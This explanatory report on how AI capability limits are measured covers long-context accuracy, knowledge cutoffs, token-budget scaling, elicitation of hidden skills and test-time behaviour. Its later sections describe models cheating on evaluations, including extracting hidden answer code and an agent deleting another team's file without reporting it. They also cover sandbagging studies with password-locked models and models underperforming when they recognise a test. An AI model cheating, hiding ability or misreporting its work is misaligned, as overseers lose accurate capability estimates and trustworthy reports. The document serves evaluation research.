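Models can make frequent mistakes when they have to act on documents much shorter than their context windows. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) had agents do office work under company handbooks of roughly 8,000 to 79,000 tokens, less than a tenth of a million-token window. The best of 30 configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in only 36.2% of attempts. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the leaders' scores. The study did not vary the length of a handbook while keeping its rules the same, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from length.

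### Why better retrieval does not settle the question

Newer models appear to be far better at finding things in long inputs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly 60 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MRCR, which gives the model a long conversation where a user has asked for many poems, essays and other pieces on various topics. The model has to reproduce the piece that answers one particular request. The gap is much too large to dismiss, but Anthropic measured both scores itself, and the gap isn't purely progress over time because Sonnet is a smaller and cheaper line of models than Opus.

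Independent evidence also shows progress. On LongBench Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 on samples of about 8,000 tokens and 71.8 on samples of about 256,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that lengthening samples within this range is no longer a useful way to make a test hard for the best models. Their benchmark uses different documents and questions at each length, so the longer samples may happen to be easier, but a drop of under three points is small by any of the standards used above.

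Yet the same Gemini model lost 29 points between the two sets in CorpusQA. Some of the drop must be due to length, since the larger set is several times longer than anything in LongBench Pro, and some is probably due to the kind of task. In a retrieval test, a model that has found the right passage can ignore everything else. To count how many of 300 companies made a loss, it has to find 300 figures and keep track of the total, and one missed company makes the answer wrong.

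A calculation shows how quickly such errors add up. Suppose a model finds each figure correctly with probability r, and the errors are independent. The chance that all k figures are right is

r^k

A model with r = 0.99 scores about 99% on a test that asks for one figure at a time. Its chance of getting 100 figures all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and for 300 figures it is about 5%. The chance of a correct answer is higher on real questions, since some errors don't change the answer, but a model with a high retrieval score can still score low on totals.

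Lu and colleagues also tested software that searches the collection first and gives Gemini 2.5 Pro only the most relevant passages. With this software, the model scored 17% on the million-token set, a third of its score when it read everything. Good searching is evidently not enough for these questions. Chen and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap in their benchmark, where models scored 7 to 11 points lower on questions about a whole document than on questions about one part of it.

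A developer's MRCR score is therefore useful evidence that a model can find a clause in an archive, but weak evidence that it can summarize how the clauses differ. Most results in this comparison come from models released in 2025 or early 2026. Later models may do better on both tasks, which a buyer can check by rerunning the sweep on their own kind of task. Some products shorten old material to keep working past the context window, so testing them measures the shortening as well as the model.

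### Stated and effective knowledge cutoffs

Developers usually state a cutoff as a single month, but a model's knowledge rarely ends that abruptly. People keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. Anthropic therefore publishes two dates for its models, one for when the training data ends and an earlier one up to which it considers the model's knowledge reliable.

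Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced a way to measure the effective cutoff. They collected versions of the same Wikipedia articles from successive months and measured how well a model predicted the text of each version. Their measure was perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the tokens before it. A low perplexity means the text fits what the model learned. If the March 2021 versions have the lowest perplexity, the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is March 2021, even if the developer states a different date.

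Effective cutoffs often differed from the stated ones. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the large amount of old material in new collections of web pages and to deduplication software that misses copies that differ slightly. If the training data holds nine old copies of an article and one recent copy, the model will mostly reproduce the old one. The stated cutoff is then misleading about what the model will answer, even though it correctly dates the newest document in the data. Someone who asks about a tax rate that changed a year before the cutoff may get the old rate.

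Outsiders usually can't get these probabilities from a closed model, but they can ask it about events from successive months and plot its accuracy by month, just as a length sweep plots accuracy by length. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about January events, 85% for February, 55% for March, 35% for April and 25% for May, and that guessing would give 25%. Its effective cutoff is February by an 80% standard, although its above-chance accuracy for April shows that it has some information about that month.

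The relevant date depends on the use. A user who wants reliable answers needs the February date, and a developer that advertises April overstates what the model reliably knows. An evaluator who wants questions the model can't have seen needs a date after the last one the model shows any knowledge of. Even May might be too early, because wrong answers don't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

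### How a wrong cutoff affects forecasting tests

The quickest way to test a model's forecasting is to ask about events that have already happened but fall after its stated cutoff, because the evaluator can mark the answers at once instead of waiting months. If the training data actually runs later than the stated date, some of the model's forecasts are recalled from that data, and the model looks better at forecasting than it is.

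Let a be the model's accuracy on genuine forecasts, m its accuracy on questions whose answers leaked, and l the share that leaked. The measured accuracy is

(1 − l)a + lm

A model with a = 65% and m = 95% will score 71% if a fifth of the questions leaked. The extra six points could easily change a ranking. An evaluator can't detect the leak from the total score, but plotting accuracy by month may show a drop a few months after the stated cutoff. A gradual leak would be harder to see, because forecasts also get worse for more distant events.

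Developers can cause such leaks without deliberately misstating anything. The stated date may apply only to the main body of training text, and the examples later used to teach the model to follow instructions may have been written after it. Hosted models can also change without notice. Paleka, Goel and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that many forms of leakage through time make it hard to trust results from past events, including claims that models forecast as well as people. A search tool can leak later information even if the model's stated cutoff is right, since a web page from before the chosen date may include later edits.

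Tests of dangerous abilities, such as OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on 20 recent software flaws, depend on cutoffs in the same way. A cutoff stated too early makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

The release date is a safer boundary than the stated cutoff, because a model whose weights no longer change can't have learned about anything that happened after its release. *ForecastBench*, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only questions that have no known answer when the model submits its forecast, so the answer can't leak through training or search. But a test of one-year forecasts then takes a year, by which time the developer has usually replaced the model.

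## What more computation, better tools and further training reveal

An evaluator can test a developer's declared capability limit by giving the model more computation, better tools or further training than the developer did. If the model scores above the limit, the limit was too low. If the score is still rising when the evaluator runs out of money, the highest score the model could reach remains unknown. The results support the limit only when extra effort stops raising the score, and only for the kinds of effort the evaluator tried. Most errors in this kind of testing make a model look less capable than it is, but further training can also make it look more capable by teaching it something it could not do before.

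### Capability as a curve

Most evaluators report one score from one token budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lets each run continue for much longer and records how many tokens the model had used when it solved the task. One long run therefore also shows the result for every smaller budget. For example, a task that took 8 million tokens counts as a success at a budget of 10 million and a failure at 5 million. Plotting the share of successes against the budget gives a curve.

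In AISI's cybersecurity tests the curve is roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points:

S(C) ≈ a + b log₂ C

Here S is the success rate, C the token budget, b the gain from each doubling, and a a constant that sets the curve's height. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. Starting from 2 million tokens, gaining 5.4 points takes an extra 2 million per attempt, but starting from 50 million, the same gain would take an extra 50 million.

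A developer can use b to estimate part of d, the most that better elicitation could add to a score. If the developer tested with C₀ tokens and an attacker can afford C₁, then d should be at least about

b log₂(C₁ / C₀)

If b is 5.4 points and an attacker has eight times the budget, the estimate comes to 16 points. A score 10 points below the cut-off would then not support a ceiling, even without a better prompt. The estimate is too high if the curve flattens between the two budgets, and every curve must flatten before it reaches 100%.

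### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, made the widest comparison so far in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks, and reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests.

Each model made five runs at every task under each of two conditions. In one, the software reported whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. In the other, the software confirmed only that each answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. Once a run passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. This technique, called context compaction, let the run continue far beyond the context window. A run stopped early if a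 second model judged that three or more answers in a row were substantively the same.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
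| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare. TerminalBench's budget rose by little more than a third, so its small gain doesn't show that it has almost nothing left to gain. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The apparent benefit of a larger budget therefore depends on which smaller budget the evaluator compares it with.

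HealthBench is the clear exception, as its score hardly changed when the token budget rose 625-fold. One likely reason is that the models had no tools for this test and nothing to check a medical answer against, whereas a coding agent can run its code to see whether it fails. But the models also had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam, and extra tokens did improve their scores on it. McFadyen and colleagues therefore leave open whether the models lacked the medical knowledge, the harness was poorly suited to the task, or the grading could not detect an improvement.

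Models differed widely around these averages. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. A budget that was large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's. A developer that keeps its old budget to keep scores comparable will understate each new model's capability by more than the last. The FrontierMath results are uncertain, though, because the test had only 12 problems and some newer models may have been trained on them.

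### True and false plateaus

McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply a curve is still rising at the largest budget by comparing the score there with the score at half that budget:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase. Growth is called weak if g is below 1. A model whose score rose from 40% to 42% over the last doubling would have a g of about 6.6 and would still be improving.

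On a small test, one run can determine whether this rule counts a model as still improving. Twelve FrontierMath problems with five runs each make 60 runs, so one late success adds 1.7 points to the score and 5.5 to g. With 100 tasks and 500 runs, it takes two late successes to change the result.

A curve can also go flat because of a limit the tester imposed. TerminalBench's public leaderboard gives each task a fixed time limit, with a median of 15 minutes. A model given 50 million tokens there would run out of time long before it ran out of tokens, so its curve would go flat. Evaluators can detect this by checking why the failed runs ended. If many ended at a time, turn or token limit, evaluators should raise that limit and test again.

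Without feedback, 34% of TerminalBench runs used up all their tokens, so the benchmark's curve is weak evidence of where the models would stop. None of the HealthBench runs ran out. They all ended because the model kept giving the same answer, which is much better evidence that more tokens would not have helped. That evidence is not conclusive, because the rule that stopped repetitive runs was itself a limit, and a model might have tried something new on its tenth answer.

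The level at which a curve flattens also matters. On AISI's simulated network attack, described below, the curves for both the oldest and the newest model flattened. McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest model had reached the limit of its abilities, while the newest had already completed most of the steps.

### What AISI's cybersecurity tests missed at small budgets

About 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity puzzles needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them, and some needed up to 50 million. An evaluator with a budget below 10 million would have listed all of them as beyond current models.

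The effect is larger on AISI's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases this horizon from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models. The 14-hour figure is rough because it is longer than any task the models attempted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours and that only six take eight hours or more.

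The token budget also affects how fast the field seems to progress. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, if the horizon doubled every four months when measured with the smaller budget, it would double every two and a half months with the larger one.

Small budgets cut off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person, and found that

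tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The comparison covers only software and cybersecurity tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

AISI still caps these puzzles at 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it. A low cap is reasonable for comparing models over time, but a developer should not base a capability ceiling on the results.

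"The Last Ones" is a harder test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that letting models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%, and that this required no special skill from the person running the model. Newer models also did better with the same number of tokens. At 10 million, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The best run overall completed 22 steps.

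By May 2026, an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. No model has completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a developer that stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for the updated Mythos Preview. But like OpenAI's Cyber Range, "The Last Ones" is easier than an attack on a well-defended company, since its network is small and undefended and the model starts with access to it.

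### Tools, feedback and separate attempts

A plateau applies only to the harness the evaluator used. McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple harness for all five of their main benchmarks and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. Better tools can raise a score that more tokens would not, as the new software around GPT-4 Turbo did. An evaluator who reaches a plateau should therefore change the tools and raise the token budget again, especially if the new tools let the model check its own work.

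Like better tools, feedback improved the model's results on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated attempts raised its success rate by 9 points without feedback and by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right. People who ask academic questions rarely have an answer key, so the 25-point gain overstates what most users would get. But someone trying to break into a computer can see whether each attempt worked, so the test with feedback is more realistic for that use.

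Evaluators also have to decide whether to spend a budget on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
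| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

So more computation can help on HealthBench, but only if the user can pick out the best of ten answers. A patient can't do that, and a doctor who can might not need the model. (HealthBench awards partial credit, so the table counts an answer as a success if it reached roughly the median score.) Separate attempts helped newer models less, and on FrontierMath three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator who divides computation between long and short runs the same way as last year may therefore underestimate what a new model can do.

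### Models trained to hide a skill

Evaluators normally can't tell how much an elicitation method has missed, because they don't know how much the model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding a known ability. They trained models to perform at full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password shows the model's true ability, so a good elicitation method should reach that score without the password.

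In their terms, a locked model that has not been given the password possesses a capability that it does not exhibit, because some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability being tested.

Further training on good examples worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a page of code. Training on one group of locked problems also tended to unlock others, sometimes even those with a different password.

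The method worked less well with poor examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on a weak model's answers, it outperformed the weak model but stayed below its true level, however many examples they added. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training rewards the good ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability if the initial examples from the weak model were good enough. An evaluator testing for an ability that no person has would also have only poor examples to start from, and might not recognise a good attempt.

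Greenblatt and colleagues used small models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) locked a much larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, and had one team build models to defeat another team's methods. Better prompts did not reliably recover hidden performance, but training on one correct answer to a question from the test fully recovered it in every model that had any.

The example had to come from a test on which the model was holding back. Training the model on tasks where it was not holding back did not improve its results on the tasks where it was, and neither did training it not to refuse. This conflicts less with the 2024 result than it seems to, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained on problems that were themselves locked. An evaluator would therefore need to train the model on each test whose result is in doubt. That requires correct answers, which for questions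 about weapons may be hard to get and dangerous to write down.

Some of the honest models in Taylor and colleagues' study also improved after one example. These models were not hiding any ability, so either the original test understated what they could do for ordinary reasons, such as an unfamiliar answer format, or the example taught them something new. In either case, an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should use the higher score.

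In the newest study, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues examined attention heads, the components inside a model that move information between words. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in a test. The researchers gave four open-weight models the same 400 questions twice, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded which heads were active together and sorted them into groups. When a model was underperforming, its heads had fewer links within their own group. This held for all four models and all four ways of forming the groups.

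Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This partly restored the models' accuracy, and did so more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did on average. The largest drop in a model's honest accuracy was 1.25 points. Adding the same information to existing prompting and training methods also improved them.

To use this method, an evaluator would need access to the model's internals and would have to compare the model when it is trying with when it is holding back. Someone who only suspects hidden ability may not know how to produce either state. A more serious limitation of all three studies is that the researchers made the models hide their abilities. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model which had learned to do so on its own might be harder to unlock. A method that fails on these test models should therefore not be used to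 support a declared limit, and one that succeeds may still fail on a real case.

### Revealing an ability or creating one

Further training may teach a model a skill it never had. If a developer trained its model on thousands of worked attacks and the score jumped, the new score would reflect the training more than the abilities of the model on sale. Using that score to set the ceiling would make the model look more dangerous than it is and lead to unnecessary safeguards.

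Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as everything it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes those behaviours more common, and creation if it brings new behaviours within reach. In their view, the distinction does not depend on whether the model learned from examples or from rewards, since either method can do both.

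They use a standard formula to show why a large gain proves little. When training rewards good answers but keeps the model close to its original behaviour, the new probability of an answer y is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) e^(R(y)/β)

Here p₀(y) is the original probability, R(y) is the reward, and β measures how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and one wrong answer the other 99%. If the right answer earns a reward of 1, the wrong answer earns 0, and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability from 1% to 60%. The score rises by 59 points, even though the model could already produce the answer before this training.

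An evaluator can check for this by sampling the original model many more times. About 300 attempts are usually enough to find an answer that appears 1% of the time. If the original model never produces the behaviour, Li and Liu see two further possibilities. The first is that the behaviour requires a chain of unlikely steps. For example, if a model succeeds at each of ten steps 30% of the time, it will complete all ten about six times in a million attempts. Search, tools or rewards for partial progress can make such a chain practical, and that counts as creation. The second is that the behaviour is wholly out of reach, and training can't produce it without bringing in new information.

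Sampling works best for long answers that nobody could guess, and is a poor check on multiple-choice questions, where a model without the relevant ability will soon pick the right letter by luck. The line between revealing a behaviour and creating it also depends on how many attempts an evaluator can make. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 attempts is accessible to someone who can make that many, but not to someone who can make only 100. Li and Liu accept this and offer no single way to measure accessible support. They also report no experiments, so it is unclear how often the check would give a definite answer.

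The amount of training also helps show whether a model already had the knowledge or learned it during training. One answered question can hardly teach a model biology, so if its score rises sharply after training on one, it almost certainly had the knowledge already. After thousands of examples, the rise could come from existing knowledge or new learning. In both cases, the evaluator should test the model on questions that were not in the training data.

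For some decisions, it makes no difference whether further training reveals an ability or creates it. If a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone with the skill and money can train the model further, so an ability that cheap training creates is as dangerous as one it reveals. The distinction does matter when people can only send prompts to a hosted model, because abilities that training would create are then a concern only if somebody steals the weights.

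### How much effort is realistic?

Another objection is that almost any declared limit can be exceeded with unlimited effort, which nobody has. A declared limit on what a student could get from a model in an evening is still useful, even if a government laboratory could get much more.

McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators should report the whole curve, because the high-budget end shows what a well-funded group could achieve and the low-budget end shows what almost anyone could afford. A developer can then declare a ceiling for each kind of user and state the budget it assumes. Readers concerned with a different kind of user can look up the result at that user's budget.

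Very large token budgets can be quite cheap. In its March 2026 tests, AISI paid an average of about $10 for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60, which a single attacker could afford. The expense falls mainly on evaluators, who have to repeat the run for many tasks and models. A developer that tests with 2 million tokens to save money is therefore underestimating what even a hobbyist could do with the model.

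Irregular, which worked with AISI on those tests, suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose that runs succeed 1% of the time when they cost $1 each, 30% when they cost $10 and 35% when they cost $60. The costs per success are $100, $33 and $171, so a criminal who wanted to break into many systems would choose the $10 budget. This is a sensible way to judge whether an attack would be profitable, but a bad way to set a ceiling for an attacker who needs only one success against a valuable target, because that attacker would willingly pay $171.

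The right token budget also changes over time, because tokens keep getting cheaper and the best models can use more of them. AISI cites a test by Epoch in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, and made progress that earlier models could not. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computation stops enabling a model to complete new tasks. Until evaluators agree on such budgets, a declared ceiling should come with a date as well as a number of tokens.

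### Results that omit the conditions

Readers often can't tell how much effort went into a published score. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on their benchmarks, including developers' announcements and system cards. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 47 gave no time limit and 28 did not give the number of answers the model could submit.

Academic papers have the same problem, and many also test old models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to sort through 112,303 papers from 2022 to early 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other applied areas. They used Epoch's capabilities index to compare the models in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran their tests.

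The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure depends heavily on test dates that Gringras and Salahshoor estimated, because only 18.4% of the papers with a readable full text stated them. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record their dates may also be more likely to choose newer models, so the true median for the whole literature could lie between the two figures.

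Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and turning this off can lower their scores substantially. Among papers on such models whose full text was readable, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. Yet about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A paper might test a small, cheap model without tools and conclude that AI fails at diagnosis, and a newspaper or regulator would have no reason to suspect that a better model might pass.

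Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and they point out that a result can be out of date and still correct. They estimate that their search found only about 60% of the relevant papers published since 2023. But an evaluator checking a developer's ceiling should be careful with this literature, because a dozen papers reporting failure can look like a dozen independent confirmations of the ceiling. If a paper does not give the model version, date, tools and reasoning setting, its result is a lower bound for an unknown setup and is almost no evidence for the ceiling.

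## When a system behaves differently under test

Giving a model more computation and better tools reveals its ability only if its results reflect what it can do. The measured limit is too high if the model cheats by satisfying the scorer without doing the task, and too low if it recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

When a system cheats on a test, it mostly inflates the scores the developer declares, though it can also lead the developer to set a capability ceiling too high and add unnecessary safeguards. When a system deliberately underperforms, the developer sets the ceiling too low, which is the more dangerous error.

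### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task it completes half the time. METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to results on tasks of different lengths:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person t hours, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

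GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
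| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference depends entirely on the scoring rule. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

Each rule makes a different assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Let a be the share of runs in which it succeeded honestly, c the share in which it cheated, and q the fraction of those cheated runs that it could have solved by permitted means. The success rate the evaluator wants is

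a + qc

Suppose a model succeeds without cheating in a fraction a of its runs and cheats in a fraction c. Let q be the fraction of the cheating runs in which it would have succeeded without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that q is 0, and counting it as success assumes that q is 1. Discarding the cheating runs gives a success rate of a/(1 − c), which assumes that the model would have succeeded in them as often as it did in the rest. If a is 40% and c is 30%, the three rules give success rates of 40%, 70% and 57%.

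METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This suits a customer, who has not received the work they asked for, but it can understate a model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly.

Discarding runs in which the model cheated is reasonable if cheating is unrelated to task difficulty. However, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey by Rogero (2026) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. The discarded runs would then mostly be ones the model was going to fail, so the estimate would be too high.

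Counting cheating as success makes sense for someone who cares only whether the model can get a result by any means. Some of the cheating may also come from unclear instructions, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But exploiting a faulty test is a different skill from writing the software, and the time a person needs to write the software is a poor measure of skill at exploiting the test.

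METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The first depends on how well METR detects cheating, and discarding the runs left no data for several informative long tasks. The test suite also has few tasks long enough to distinguish such high values. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If β were 0.6, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours would imply success rates of about 45%, 71% and 85% on 16-hour tasks. Across five tasks, the lowest and highest rates differ by only about two successes.

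METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones.

If cheating had inflated OpenAI's scores as well, METR's conclusion would be even more secure, because the model's real ability would be lower. The conclusion would be weaker if the model had underperformed, and METR did see it reason about the test environment. The trend is also poor evidence against a sudden jump, because extrapolating from it assumes that no jump occurred. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, at High, the level below Critical. That rating fits METR's conclusion, but OpenAI was assessing its own model.

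### How often models cheat

The security company Gray Swan tests new models on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

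The table shows rates from early December 2026. The rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report on the tracker.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
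| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8% to nearly 63%, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. Gray Swan (2026) funds its public tests itself but also does private work for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's own open-weight models were among those that cheated most, so the partnership doesn't seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favor.

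The same models can have much higher rates on another test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built CheatBench by planting ready-made answers in tasks without explicitly forbidding their use. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to cheat 48.2% of the time, whereas its rate on Gray Swan's test was at most 9.5%. Opus 5.5's rate on CheatBench was 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's test.

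One reason a system may behave differently under test is the mix of tasks. On CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 5% of the time on some game tasks and 100% of the time on some knowledge work, such as writing reports. If a test contained only these two kinds of task, the overall cheating rate would be 24% if one-fifth of the tasks were knowledge work and 81% if four-fifths were.

Studies also report cheating as a share of different totals. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode audited 22 models on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed in 41.5% of runs but solved the puzzle honestly in only 26.1%. Cheating therefore accounts for 37.1% of the passes but 15.4% of all runs. An earlier audit by CAISI, a centre at NIST, found cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. CAISI counted only runs in which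 a model solved a puzzle by finding the solution online, and it looked at older models, so the two audits don't show how much cheating has increased.

The prompt also affects how often models cheat. The cheating rate Kouremetis measured fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest warning, but four of the models cheated more when warned. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR result in which asking a model to use only the methods the task's designer intended raised its cheating rate from 80% to 95%.

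Even the ranking of models by how often they cheat can change between tests. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI found that all five models it examined tried to cheat on cybersecurity puzzles. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate in METR's tests, came second with 12.6%. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and suspects that training methods matter more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) supports that suspicion. It reports rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models, with sharp differences linked to how developers had trained them.

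All these rates depend on how well the evaluators detected cheating. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), reading only the runs with suspiciously high scores missed, on some tasks, most of the cheating found by reading every run, because many attempts to cheat had failed. AISI uses an automated monitor to detect cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, because models don't reliably report their own cheating.

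The effect on a declared score can be large. Rogero cites an audit by the software company Cursor, which judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving a known solution. If a model scored 70% with the same share of retrieved solutions, only about 26 points would be work it had demonstrably done itself. It might have solved some of the other tasks without retrieving the solutions, but the score wouldn't be enough to tell which.

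### Evidence of deliberate underperformance

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can lead to underperformance if the model also treats a high score as something to avoid. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave models a reason to avoid high scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

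*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) goes further, using prompts designed to make a model more likely to recognize a test. The models underperformed more, except when writing code. On coding tasks, some said they intended to underperform but then wrote correct programs. A low score on a coding test may therefore be less suspicious than a low score on a question-and-answer test, although the evidence comes from one set of experiments.

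These studies show that models can underperform, but not how often they do so without such prompts. A summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026), says that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no evidence of spontaneous underperformance. The summary predates the newest models.

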